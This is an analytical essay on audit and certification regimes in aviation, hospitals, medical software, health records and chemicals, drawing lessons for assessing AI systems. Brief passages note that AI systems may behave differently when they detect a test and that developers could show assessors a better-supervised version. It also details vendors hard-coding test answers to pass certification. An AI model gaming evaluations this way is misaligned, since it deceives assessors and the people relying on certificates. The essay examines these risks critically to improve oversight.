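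Deaths are an even noisier measure. IATA's "fatality risk" adds up the share of people on board who died in each accident and divides the total by the number of flights. For unregistered airlines it was 0.00 per million flights in 2024, so nearly all of that year's 244 on-board deaths were at registered airlines. In 2025 the risk for unregistered airlines rose to 0.45, against 0.17 for all airlines. But the deadliest accident of 2025, which killed 241 people on board and 19 on the ground, involved Air India, an IATA member. These figures show that a registered airline can have a catastrophic accident, but not that the audit is useless, since registered airlines carry most of the traffic and a few large crashes dominate the totals.

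The 2006 membership rule might allow a proper before-and-after study, because it pushed existing members to take the audit at a time that not all of them had chosen. IOSA probably prevents some accidents, since it makes airlines correct specific faults, but without such a study, the published rates make its effect look much better established than it is.

An airline needs a government licence to apply for IOSA registration, and IATA suspends the registration if the regulator suspends the licence. The private audit adds a common standard and spares airlines duplicate inspections, but governments keep the power to ground an airline.

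### How the FAA delegates its checks

An airline audit mostly takes the aircraft's approved design as given. Checking the design is the regulator's job, and in the United States the FAA has delegated part of it for more than 50 years. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that the FAA delegates because it has limited staff and manufacturers' engineers know their own products best. Regulators in other countries also delegate.

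Under a system the FAA established in 2005, a manufacturer can set up a unit of its own employees to act for the agency. At Boeing these employees, called authorised representatives, checked whether designs met FAA rules. The FAA meant to delegate the review of well-understood or low-risk designs and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety.

The 737 MAX made that distinction difficult. It was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, so most of it was familiar. But its larger engines, in a new position, made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle at which its wings met the air.

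In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 Max to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the delegated tasks eventually included the plans for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered MCAS.

### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

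The House investigators traced several important facts that Boeing's staff knew and the FAA, or the relevant officials within it, did not:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
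- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Their minutes warned that presenting it as new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan, and the investigators had no evidence that the FAA heard about this reasoning.
- In 2016 an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.
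- In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. The plane crashed soon after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157 people.

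The airlines may have contributed to the crashes, but an aircraft that can crash because one sensor fails and the crew doesn't guess the remedy in time has a serious design flaw. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and regained control by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain's maintenance report left out that step, so the next crew did not know about it. Both airlines were also accused of poor maintenance. But the earlier crew had needed advice from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

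### Why the checks failed

Much of this was within the rules. The House report acknowledges that some of the representatives' failures to speak up broke no FAA regulation, and that Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This is more worrying than simple rule-breaking, because stricter enforcement of the same rules would not have been enough.

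The representatives also had reasons to keep quiet. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The watchdog found that Boeing's arrangements did not give the delegated staff enough independence. Some of them noticed the right problems, so a lack of expertise was not the main difficulty. They raised their concerns with an employer that wanted to keep to its schedule and avoid expensive pilot training, and nothing required them to also tell the regulator.

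The evidence against delegating a new, safety-critical function is much stronger than the evidence against delegation in general. More delegation coincided with large improvements in aviation safety over the preceding two decades, and the House investigators looked only at Boeing's unit. The FAA's own failures also weaken the case for having it do all the checking itself. Its offices communicated poorly with each other about MCAS, and its managers sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, including over lightning protection on the 787.

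An independent assessor would also have missed the problem if it had seen only the documents Boeing chose to provide, or had assessed MCAS before the redesign and never heard about the change. Someone assessing an AI system would need to see unfavourable test results and internal objections, and to learn promptly when the developer gives the system new powers.

### Reform after the crashes

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and the aircraft stayed out of service for 20 months, as Shepardson (2021) reported for Reuters. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the work to return it to service, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, one of the questions the original certification had got wrong.

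In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and it requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf. These changes address both the missing information and the representatives' dependence on Boeing, although Boeing still pays them.

The Act also ordered an expert review of delegation. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) lists the panel's 53 recommendations: 44 to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA agreed with all of them. Such a long list, more than three years after the Act, suggests that the law had not fixed Boeing's part of the system.

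The department's watchdog made 14 recommendations in 2021, and its online record lists two as still open. Those two are for the FAA to improve how its Aircraft Evaluation Group documents approvals and flight tests, and to update the rule for changed products, which governs how a manufacturer can add new technology to an old design, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

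## Hospitals: accreditation by the Joint Commission

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, relies on private bodies to inspect most of the hospitals it pays. A hospital accredited by one of these bodies has "deemed status", which means it can qualify for payment without a routine government inspection. The largest is the Joint Commission, a non-profit that also certifies hospitals' use of AI.

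### How the certificate became a route to federal payment

The American College of Surgeons began inspecting hospitals against a short list of minimum standards in 1918. In 1951 it joined other medical and hospital associations in founding the Joint Commission, which took over the work. Accreditation became much more valuable in 1965, when the law that created Medicare treated hospitals accredited by the Commission as meeting the programme's health and safety requirements. Hospitals could, and still can, ask their state's inspection agency to check them instead.

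Because the Commission's authority came directly from the statute, the government had little control over it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, could put other accrediting bodies on probation or withdraw their authority, but only Congress could take these steps against the Commission's hospital programme, as GAO's *Medicare* (2004) explained. Congress ended this privilege with a 2008 law, and since July 2010 the Commission has needed CMS's approval, as its competitors do.

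In the 2021 fiscal year, 82% of the 4,272 hospitals in Medicare had deemed status, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). These figures exclude psychiatric hospitals and the small, mostly rural "critical access" hospitals. The Commission accredited 2,922 of the hospitals with deemed status, and three smaller bodies accredited the rest.

Since hospitals can choose a state inspection instead, accreditation is more voluntary for them than INPO membership is for a nuclear utility. But accreditation is often quicker, because CMS tells state agencies to give low priority to a new facility's first inspection if an accrediting body could do it. A new hospital may therefore wait a long time for the state.

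### What happens in a survey

The Commission calls its inspections "surveys". They take about a week and happen every 18 to 36 months, according to AcademyHealth. Since 2006 the Commission has not announced the date in advance.

Surveyors spend much of the week tracing individual patients' care through the hospital, perhaps from the emergency department to surgery and then to a ward. At each stage they ask staff what they did and compare the answers with the records. This could reveal that the ward never learned about a drug the emergency department had given, which a review of the hospital's written policies would not show. Surveyors also tour the building and look at infection control and the handling of medicines.

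Medicare's rules classify a hospital's deficiency as "condition-level" if it is serious enough to endanger patients or limit the hospital's ability to provide adequate care, and as "standard-level" if it is less serious. If surveyors find a condition-level deficiency at a new applicant, the accrediting body must refuse accreditation until the hospital has corrected the problem and passed a second survey. An accredited hospital can generally keep its accreditation while it carries out a plan of correction.

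The Commission rarely refuses accreditation. In the 2021 fiscal year it reported four denials from 913 hospital surveys, while DNV, a smaller competitor, reported 13 from 167. New applicants, whom the rules treat more strictly, made up a much larger share of DNV's surveys, so these numbers don't prove that the Commission was more lenient. However, CMS found that some accrediting bodies had recorded findings as less serious than the evidence warranted, which would also keep denials low.

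The government can act directly against an accredited hospital. State agencies investigate complaints, and if they find a serious deficiency, CMS can remove the hospital's deemed status and put it under state supervision. A hospital that still doesn't fix the problem loses its place in Medicare. CMS (2026) reported that some facilities had remained accredited even after Medicare expelled them over quality and safety, but it did not name the accrediting bodies.

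### The deficiencies that surveys missed

Since 1972, Congress has required the government to check the Commission's hospital surveys. Until 2020, it did this mainly by sending state inspectors to a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of a survey. The inspectors inspected each hospital in full without knowing what the surveyors had found. CMS then compared the two sets of findings and judged whether each serious deficiency had probably existed at the time of the survey.

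GAO analysed the results for 500 hospitals that the Commission had accredited. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, and the Commission had missed the problems at 123 of those. The later figures come from CMS.

| Fiscal year | Hospitals inspected twice | With serious deficiencies, according to the state | Of these, missed by the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 500 | 157 (31%) | 123 (78%) |
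| 2019 | 88 | 43 (49%) | 37 (86%) |
| 2020, to early March | 26 | 11 (42%) | 10 (91%) |

Just over half of the deficiencies that the Commission missed in 2000–2002 concerned hospital buildings, including fire safety. At one hospital in Alabama, several exits had no emergency lighting, and the fire alarms and sprinklers had not had their required annual inspections. But the Commission also missed 80 of the 134 serious deficiencies in patient care. At a hospital in Texas, these included poor supervision of temporary nurses and failures to prepare and give drugs as the law required.

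The Commission called GAO's findings misleading. Its president, Dennis O'Leary, told American Medical News (2004) that the hospitals had met 98% of Medicare's requirements. His figure is correct, since state inspectors had checked about 11,000 requirements across the 500 hospitals and found 241 serious deficiencies. But nearly a third of the hospitals had at least one serious deficiency, and a single failure in infection control can harm many patients. The Commission conceded that it needed to check fire safety better. In *‘Surveyors will be more watchful than ever,’ expert says*, a Commission representative said it would add engineers to surveys of higher-risk hospitals.

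Some of the Commission's other objections were stronger. It said that state inspectors interpreted the rules differently, and GAO's figures support this. Inspectors in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45% of their inspections. The figure was under 10% in Florida and New York, and Louisiana's inspectors found none. GAO also counted only the problems that the Commission had missed and the states had found. If two equally good teams each notice about half of a hospital's problems, the second will find many that the first missed. GAO's count is therefore strong evidence that a single survey misses a lot, but it is only weak evidence that state inspectors do better.

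Unannounced surveys, which GAO had hoped would help, began between the two periods in the table. The later results are no better, but they don't show that the change failed. The newer samples are small, and state inspectors found problems at a larger share of hospitals, perhaps because they had become stricter. CMS also counts a whole survey as a miss if the Commission overlooked any serious deficiency that the state found, even if it noticed two out of three.

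### Patients' results at accredited hospitals

A survey could miss many deficiencies and still be useful if preparing for it made hospitals safer. In a 2018 BMJ paper, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. They used the records of 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 or over who were admitted in 2014 for one of 15 common medical conditions or six types of surgery.

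After adjustment for differences in risk, 10.2% of medical patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, against 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals. This difference did not meet the researchers' preset standard for statistical significance. Slightly fewer medical patients returned within 30 days at accredited hospitals, 22.4% against 23.2%. Results after surgery were about the same. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher, at 3.4 stars against 3.2. *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* (Commins, 2018) reported that the researchers also found that the Commission's hospitals did no better than those accredited by other bodies.

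The study compares private inspection with government inspection. Every hospital in it had one or the other, so the results do not show that inspecting hospitals is useless. The two groups also differ in ways that are hard to adjust for. For instance, two thirds of critical access hospitals use the state route, and a small rural hospital has different staff, equipment and patients from a large city one.

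The study is evidence against the idea that accreditation makes hospitals much safer than state inspection does. State agencies typically inspect every three to five years, while accredited hospitals have a survey at least every three years, so the accredited group probably had more frequent checks and still did only slightly better, if at all. This is disappointing for hospitals that pay for accreditation hoping to improve care. It matters less for Medicare, which mainly needs the private inspection to be about as good as the public one.

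Pellegrini (2019), responding to the BMJ study, argued that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve. He also cited a count of 170 published articles, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four were negative. The count is weaker evidence than it appears, because it weights weak and strong studies equally and researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no effect.

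A 2021 systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits and five reported none. The studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality covered only the Joint Commission's programme and a Danish one. Several of them found fewer deaths at hospitals that complied closely with the standards than at hospitals that complied poorly. This could easily be a selection effect, because a well-run hospital would probably meet the standards and have fewer deaths even without accreditation.

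The same problem affects *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), most of whose authors worked for the Commission. It examined whether hospitals gave recommended treatments in 2004 and 2008. Accredited hospitals improved more than unaccredited ones, but they had also started ahead.

*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) evaluated Mexico's national programme using a better design, following hospitals before and after accreditation and comparing them with a control group. It found no significant overall improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and deaths in hospital rose. The researchers suggested that accredited hospitals might have begun to receive sicker patients, but deaths also rose among heart attack patients, who are all seriously ill. Mexico's programme is not the Commission's,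 so the result is weak evidence about American hospitals, but it does show that the number of favourable studies in the literature can't be accepted uncritically.

### What changes when the surveyors arrive

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, avoided the selection effect by comparing each hospital with itself. They compared Medicare admissions during the week of a Commission survey with those in the three weeks before and after it, at 1,984 hospitals surveyed between 2008 and 2012.

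Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03% of patients admitted during survey weeks died within 30 days, against 7.21% in other weeks. The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. After adjustment, the drop there was 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true effect could be tiny or about twice the estimate. If teaching hospitals sustained the improvement all year, about 3,600 fewer patients might die.

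It is not clear what the hospitals did differently. Admissions and length of stay did not change significantly, and neither did the researchers' other measures of safety. Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, reports that the researchers suggested doctors and nurses were more vigilant because someone was watching. The Commission told Becker's Hospital Review that it supported the researchers' call for hospitals to work out what they do differently in survey weeks and do it all year.

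This is good evidence that the presence of surveyors affects care, provided that hospitals could not influence when surveys took place. That is somewhat doubtful, because some accrediting bodies have let hospitals pick "black-out" dates for surveys, and a hospital could use these to exclude its most difficult weeks. On the other hand, a hospital that expected a survey might improve its care in the weeks beforehand, which would make the measured effect too small.

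The study doesn't show whether accreditation has a lasting benefit. Its result does suggest that surveyors see a hospital in an unusually good week, which is awkward for the Commission. An AI developer could go further by giving assessors a version of a system, or a level of human supervision, that ordinary users don't get.

### Fees, consulting and the hospitals' influence

Hospitals pay the body that accredits them and can move to a competitor, so an accrediting body that is too strict may lose customers. Hospital managers also help run these bodies. CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026) noted that most board members had ties to facilities their organisation accredited, and that many were chief executives or other senior managers there.

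Consulting creates another conflict, because some accrediting bodies, or companies linked to them, charge hospitals for mock surveys and other advice on how to pass. The Commission has had a non-profit consulting affiliate, Joint Commission Resources, since 1986, according to GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006). Credentialing Resource Center's *Stark* reports that nine of the affiliate's 17 directors also sat on the Commission's board and that CMS had no oversight of the affiliate.

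When CMS asked for views on such consulting in 2018, it received 128 comments, which split about evenly. Accrediting bodies and their clients mostly saw no conflict. They said internal barriers separated the consultants from the surveyors, and consulting helped hospitals understand the rules and improve care. Critics replied that an accrediting body might overlook a client's failings to make its advice look effective, or exaggerate a hospital's failings to sell it more advice.

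The Commission has long defended its approach as helping hospitals improve rather than enforcing rules. This has some merit, since a hospital may be more open with an adviser than with an enforcer. But Medicare uses accreditation to decide which hospitals to pay, so it needs an accreditor that is willing to deny accreditation.

### The 2026 rule

CMS proposed stricter rules for accrediting bodies in February 2024 and published the final version on 16 June 2026. The rules take effect on 16 June 2027. Accrediting bodies will then have to use Medicare's requirements as their minimum standard and withdraw accreditation from any facility that Medicare expels.

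The rule also restricts consulting. According to CMS (2026), an accrediting body may not conduct a mock survey for a facility before its first survey or in the 12 months before a renewal, and it may not consult in response to a complaint. The body's owners and employees may not take part in surveys of facilities they have ties to. Hospitals will still pay the bodies that inspect them, and they can still buy advice from those bodies earlier in a three-year cycle.

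CMS also tightened the definition of "unannounced", so that a hospital must not learn of a survey before the team arrives. Some hospitals had told the agency that they knew when to expect one. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* gives some of the clues, such as a survey in the same month of every cycle or a request for payment shortly before the visit. The hospitals' trade association, AHA (2024), had asked CMS to keep a limited number of black-out dates and allow same-day notice. Hospitals have legitimate reasons to want some warning, but the results from survey weeks suggest that it would make inspections less representative.

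The most questionable change is to how CMS checks the accrediting bodies. Its old method was to have a hospital fully inspected a second time within 60 days and compare the two reports. CMS suspended these second inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the new rule replaces them with direct observation. State inspectors will accompany the accrediting bodies' surveyors and score their work, and a body that performs poorly must publish a plan to improve. The AHA welcomes the lighter burden on hospitals, which will no longer face two full inspections. Observers may also notice bad technique that comparing two reports would miss.

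But surveyors, like hospital staff, may work more carefully when someone is watching. Under the old method, a second team inspected the same hospital without seeing the first team's findings, so CMS could estimate what surveyors overlooked on an ordinary visit. CMS would have done better to keep a few of those inspections alongside the new ones.

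## Medical software: the FDA's precertification pilot and certified health records

Medical software can change every week, whereas hospital wards and routines change fairly slowly, so surveyors can visit a hospital once every few years. American agencies have tried two ways of certifying medical software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, spent five years testing whether it could judge a software company once and then look less closely at its products. A separate federal programme certifies electronic health records, the software that holds patients' notes, prescriptions and test results. Vendors don't have to take part, but the government paid billions of dollars to doctors and hospitals that used certified products.

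### The plan for precertification

Some software, such as an app that diagnoses an irregular heartbeat, counts as a medical device under American law. The law dates from 1976 and sorts devices into three classes, with heavier requirements for riskier ones. The FDA launched its precertification pilot in July 2017. In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency explained that the 1976 system suits software poorly because developers keep improving a product after release. According to RAPS, a society for people who work in medical regulation, an FDA official named O'Leary said the pilot was meant to make better use of "what we can learn about an organization, rather than just about a product".

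Under precertification, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends*, the FDA would appraise the company, then decide whether a particular product needed review before sale. Any such review would be shorter than usual. Once the product was on sale, the FDA would use data from real use to check that it was still safe and effective. In effect, certifying the company and monitoring its products would replace part of the review before sale.

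The appraisal covered five "excellence principles": patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture, which means looking for problems before users report them. The FDA broke these down into 12 practical elements, including risk management, control of changes, testing and management of outside suppliers' work.

Nine companies took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget before collecting the same information from ten or more people or companies. Because the group was small and every company had volunteered, the FDA could learn a lot about how capable companies work, but the pilot was a poor test of whether an appraisal would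 identify a bad one.

### Appraisals and parallel reviews

FDA staff visited companies and held remote sessions, speaking to software and security engineers, clinical staff, customer service and human resources. They also looked at the measures each company used to monitor its own work. The FDA collected 250 of these measures and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and "rollbacks", in which a company withdraws an update and restores the previous version. The FDA learned more from following these measures over time than from reading companies' written procedures.

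The staff also noticed that companies differed in maturity. Some could show that they followed their documented process. Others could also show that they used their measurements to keep a product safe, and the most mature could point to a specific occasion when they had used those measurements to improve it. This distinction seems useful for any certificate awarded to an organisation, since a company can follow a process faithfully without learning from it.

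However, the FDA had not fixed its criteria in advance because it did not want to constrain the design of the appraisal too early. As a result, the appraisals were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. The FDA also could not compel the companies to provide extra information, and what they volunteered was hard to compare across companies.

The agency then tested whether an appraisal could replace some of the paperwork in a product application. It first went back to applications it had already reviewed and considered a summary of the company's appraisal in place of certain software documents. The summary was workable either as a bare statement that the company was precertified, which reviewers would accept without looking further, or as a detailed report that they could examine in depth. Summaries of intermediate length "prompted more questions than they answered", particularly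 for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. AI certificates could easily have the same problem, because a hospital's technical staff may get little out of a two-page summary from an assessor they don't know.

In the second test, volunteer companies submitted new applications through the "De Novo" route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA reviewed each product in the normal way and based its decision on that review alone. It also assembled a "mock" package from the company's appraisal and a shortened review, to see whether this would have been enough to judge the product safe and effective.

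This was a good design because it put no patients at risk and compared two methods on the same product, which avoids the selection effect. But few devices were available for it, and the FDA's findings do not include how often the two reviews agreed.

### Why the FDA ended the pilot

In September 2022 the FDA closed the pilot and concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its existing legal powers. One reason was the limit of nine companies. Another was that when the FDA authorises a new type of device through the De Novo route, it sets conditions that also apply to later devices of the same type. Conditions designed around a precertified company would therefore have applied to competitors that had never been appraised. The FDA asked for a new law, which it said could add to the existing routes instead of replacing them.

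Jones (2022), in *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, complained that the FDA's report was "free of any 'key findings'" and asked whether it was meant to be "wishy-washy". The complaint is fair with regard to numbers, but the report does contain one important finding, unrelated to the FDA's legal powers. The agency concluded that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for higher-risk and novel ones. It was not even ready to identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

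In *Digital Health Precertification*, Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, argues that precertification deserves a second look and more support from Congress. Congress could remove the legal obstacles, but appraising a company would still not help determine whether a particular product works.

The basic objection to judging the company rather than the product is that a good company can ship a bad product. For example, a developer with excellent testing and a quick response to complaints might train an app that detects irregular heartbeats mostly on data from younger people. The app might then miss the condition in older patients, and a review of how the company manages defects would not reveal this. The risk is greatest when a company enters an unfamiliar area, because its record comes from other products. But even experienced companies can make unsafe products, as Boeing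 did when it designed MCAS for the 737 MAX, despite its decades of experience and the FAA's trust.

The FDA assumed that consistent, rigorous processes result in safe software. This is plausible on average, but the pilot did not test it by comparing the appraisals with harm to patients. A more modest version of the idea is much easier to defend. Much of what a company submits about its development process is the same for every product, so the FDA could assess that once and use its product reviews to examine clinical performance, security and anything else specific to the device. The agency suggested roughly this approach for the future.

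### Certification of electronic health records

Health record certification, by contrast, applied to products. In 2009 Congress created "financial carrots and sticks" to move doctors and hospitals from paper to electronic records (Ropes & Gray, *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks*, 2017). To receive the incentive payments, they had to adopt certified software and show that they were making "meaningful use" of it.

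The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs the certification programme. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) still describes it as voluntary. A vendor can sell uncertified software, but few doctors would have wanted a product that disqualified them from the payments. The pressure on vendors to certify came through their customers, much as Medicare's money makes accreditation attractive to hospitals.

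A vendor had to declare that its product met the government's criteria and then pass a test by an independent, accredited certifier. The tests followed published scripts that specified what the vendor had to demonstrate and which data to use. With published scripts, every vendor gets the same test, small companies know what to build, and two certifiers should reach the same result. But a vendor that knows which examples the certifier will use can also prepare for only those examples.

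### The eClinicalWorks case

The US government alleged that eClinicalWorks, one of the country's largest vendors of electronic health records, built its software to pass a certification test without meeting the underlying requirement. Certified software was supposed to retrieve any drug's standard code, which lets different computer systems recognise the same medicine, from a complete database. The test required only 16 of these codes. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company typed those 16 directly into its software instead of building the general function. The certifier passed the product, and doctors who used it claimed incentive payments for having certified software.

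The government also said that the software did not accurately record users' actions in its audit log. In certain situations it failed to reliably record orders for diagnostic imaging or to check whether drugs interacted. It also did not meet the requirements for moving patients' data to another vendor's system. A lost order for a scan can delay a diagnosis, and a missed interaction can lead to a dangerous prescription, but the Justice Department's announcement did not identify any injured patients. The government's legal claim was that eClinicalWorks had hidden the faults from its certifier and so caused its customers to make false claims for federal payments. The government also alleged that the company had paid customers kickbacks to promote the product.

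The case began when a user of the software, Brendan Delaney, sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Delaney was a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency. The government took over the case and settled it in 2017 for $155 million. The company and three of its founders were jointly liable for $154.92 million, a developer paid $50,000, and two project managers paid $15,000 each. Delaney received about $30 million. The settlement resolved allegations only, and no court found the company liable.

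eClinicalWorks also accepted five years of closer oversight. It had to hire an independent organisation to assess its software quality controls and report to the government every six months. It had to tell customers promptly about safety problems and keep a full list of them online. Customers could get updated software free of charge, or have their data moved to another vendor without a penalty.

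RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement* quotes Stanley Nachimson, a health technology consultant, who compared the case to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Volkswagen's cars detected the test and polluted less during it, as some AI systems may behave differently when they detect a test. The drug-code trick was cruder because it worked without detecting the test, as long as the test examples stayed the same.

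The certifier could easily have guarded against this by picking the 16 codes at random from the full database on the day of the test. A product containing only 16 of the many thousands of codes would almost certainly have failed on the first. One containing half of them would have had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. But one containing 90% would still have passed about 19% of the time, so the certifier would need a larger sample to catch smaller gaps. Random sampling also works less well for faults that appear only in unusual situations, as some of the other alleged faults did.

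The way the case came to light is less encouraging for voluntary AI certificates, because an accredited, independent certifier had approved the software and an outsider with technical knowledge had to challenge it. Delaney could sue under the False Claims Act because federal payments depended on the certificate. Someone who discovered the same trick in a certified recruitment program bought by private employers could not sue under that law or expect a similar reward.

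### Later cases and testing in real use

Two other vendors later settled similar allegations. Greenway Health agreed to pay $57.25 million in 2019 over allegations that it had modified the software used in its test run to make the certifier believe the product could handle the required clinical vocabulary. In 2023 NextGen Healthcare agreed to pay $31 million after the government alleged that it had passed with the help of an additional program designed only to perform the test scripts. These cases suggest that the problem was not limited to one company, but they are not evidence that vendors continued cheating after 2017, because the certificates dated from around the same period as the eClinicalWorks case.

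ONC later required developers to test certified products in real use. ONC's *Overview and Key Dates* (2024) describes how developers filed plans for these tests and then submitted results. Such testing addresses the weakness of a script known in advance, because doctors prescribe far more than 16 drugs. But doctors were presumably also prescribing other drugs with eClinicalWorks' software before the settlement. Real use exposes a fault only if someone records it and tells the certifier, and here developers wrote the plans and reported their own results.

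### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

ONC has since decided to reduce these requirements. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revising seven, according to AHIMA's *HTI-5 Summary FAQ* (2025). Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule of October 2026 removes only 14, revises seven and keeps 39 unchanged. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

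ONC retreated most on privacy and security. It had planned to remove all 13 of those criteria but kept them after most commenters objected. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that favours the rule, reports that healthcare providers feared having to check these features themselves. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have little power to negotiate with vendors.

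It did remove the programme's main requirements for predictive AI. Under a 2023 rule, certified software with predictive tools, such as those that identify patients likely to deteriorate, had to show clinicians a "model card". The card described the tool's training data, how the developer had validated the tool for different groups of people, and who had funded it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks and keep the information up to date. Pennic reports that certifiers will no longer audit how developers monitor "model drift", the loss of accuracy that can occur as patients or medical practice change.

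ONC's reasons were that it had not seen benefits to justify the cost, and that busy clinicians made little use of the cards. The second reason is believable, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool could also use the card, and it has more time and more reason than a doctor in the middle of a shift to look at how the developer validated the tool. The argument that saved the privacy criteria also applies here, since a small rural hospital can't easily check whether a prediction tool works on patients like its own.

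The checks on real use will shrink as well. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* reports that even before the final rule, ONC had told developers it did not expect them to submit test plans to their certifiers. Gayed reports that the rule abolishes the annual plans and limits the reporting of results to certain interfaces for exchanging data, including those that doctors use to ask insurers to approve treatment in advance. Those interfaces do not include electronic prescribing, the function that needs the drug codes. Vendors will also be able to declare that they meet the usability criterion, which covers whether a confusing design could lead to medical errors, instead of proving it in laboratory tests.

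## Chemical plants and factories: Responsible Care and workplace-safety certificates

American chemical companies spent more than a decade judging their own compliance with Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme, before their trade association required outside certification. The programme's results are easier to study than those of most schemes because factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report their emissions to the government since 1987, whether or not they belong to the programme. Researchers can compare members with non-members before and after the programme began.

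### Responsible Care without outside checks

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Polls found that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careless company's accident could also hurt careful ones. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000.

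Every member of the association had to adopt the programme. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, covering pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health and safety, distribution, the handling of products by customers and suppliers, and emergency planning with local communities. King and Lenox (2000) explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes required companies to have certain processes but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

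Each company assessed itself once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, whereas INPO sent its own inspectors to nuclear plants. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The approach was lenient partly because antitrust law restricts how far competitors can punish each other.

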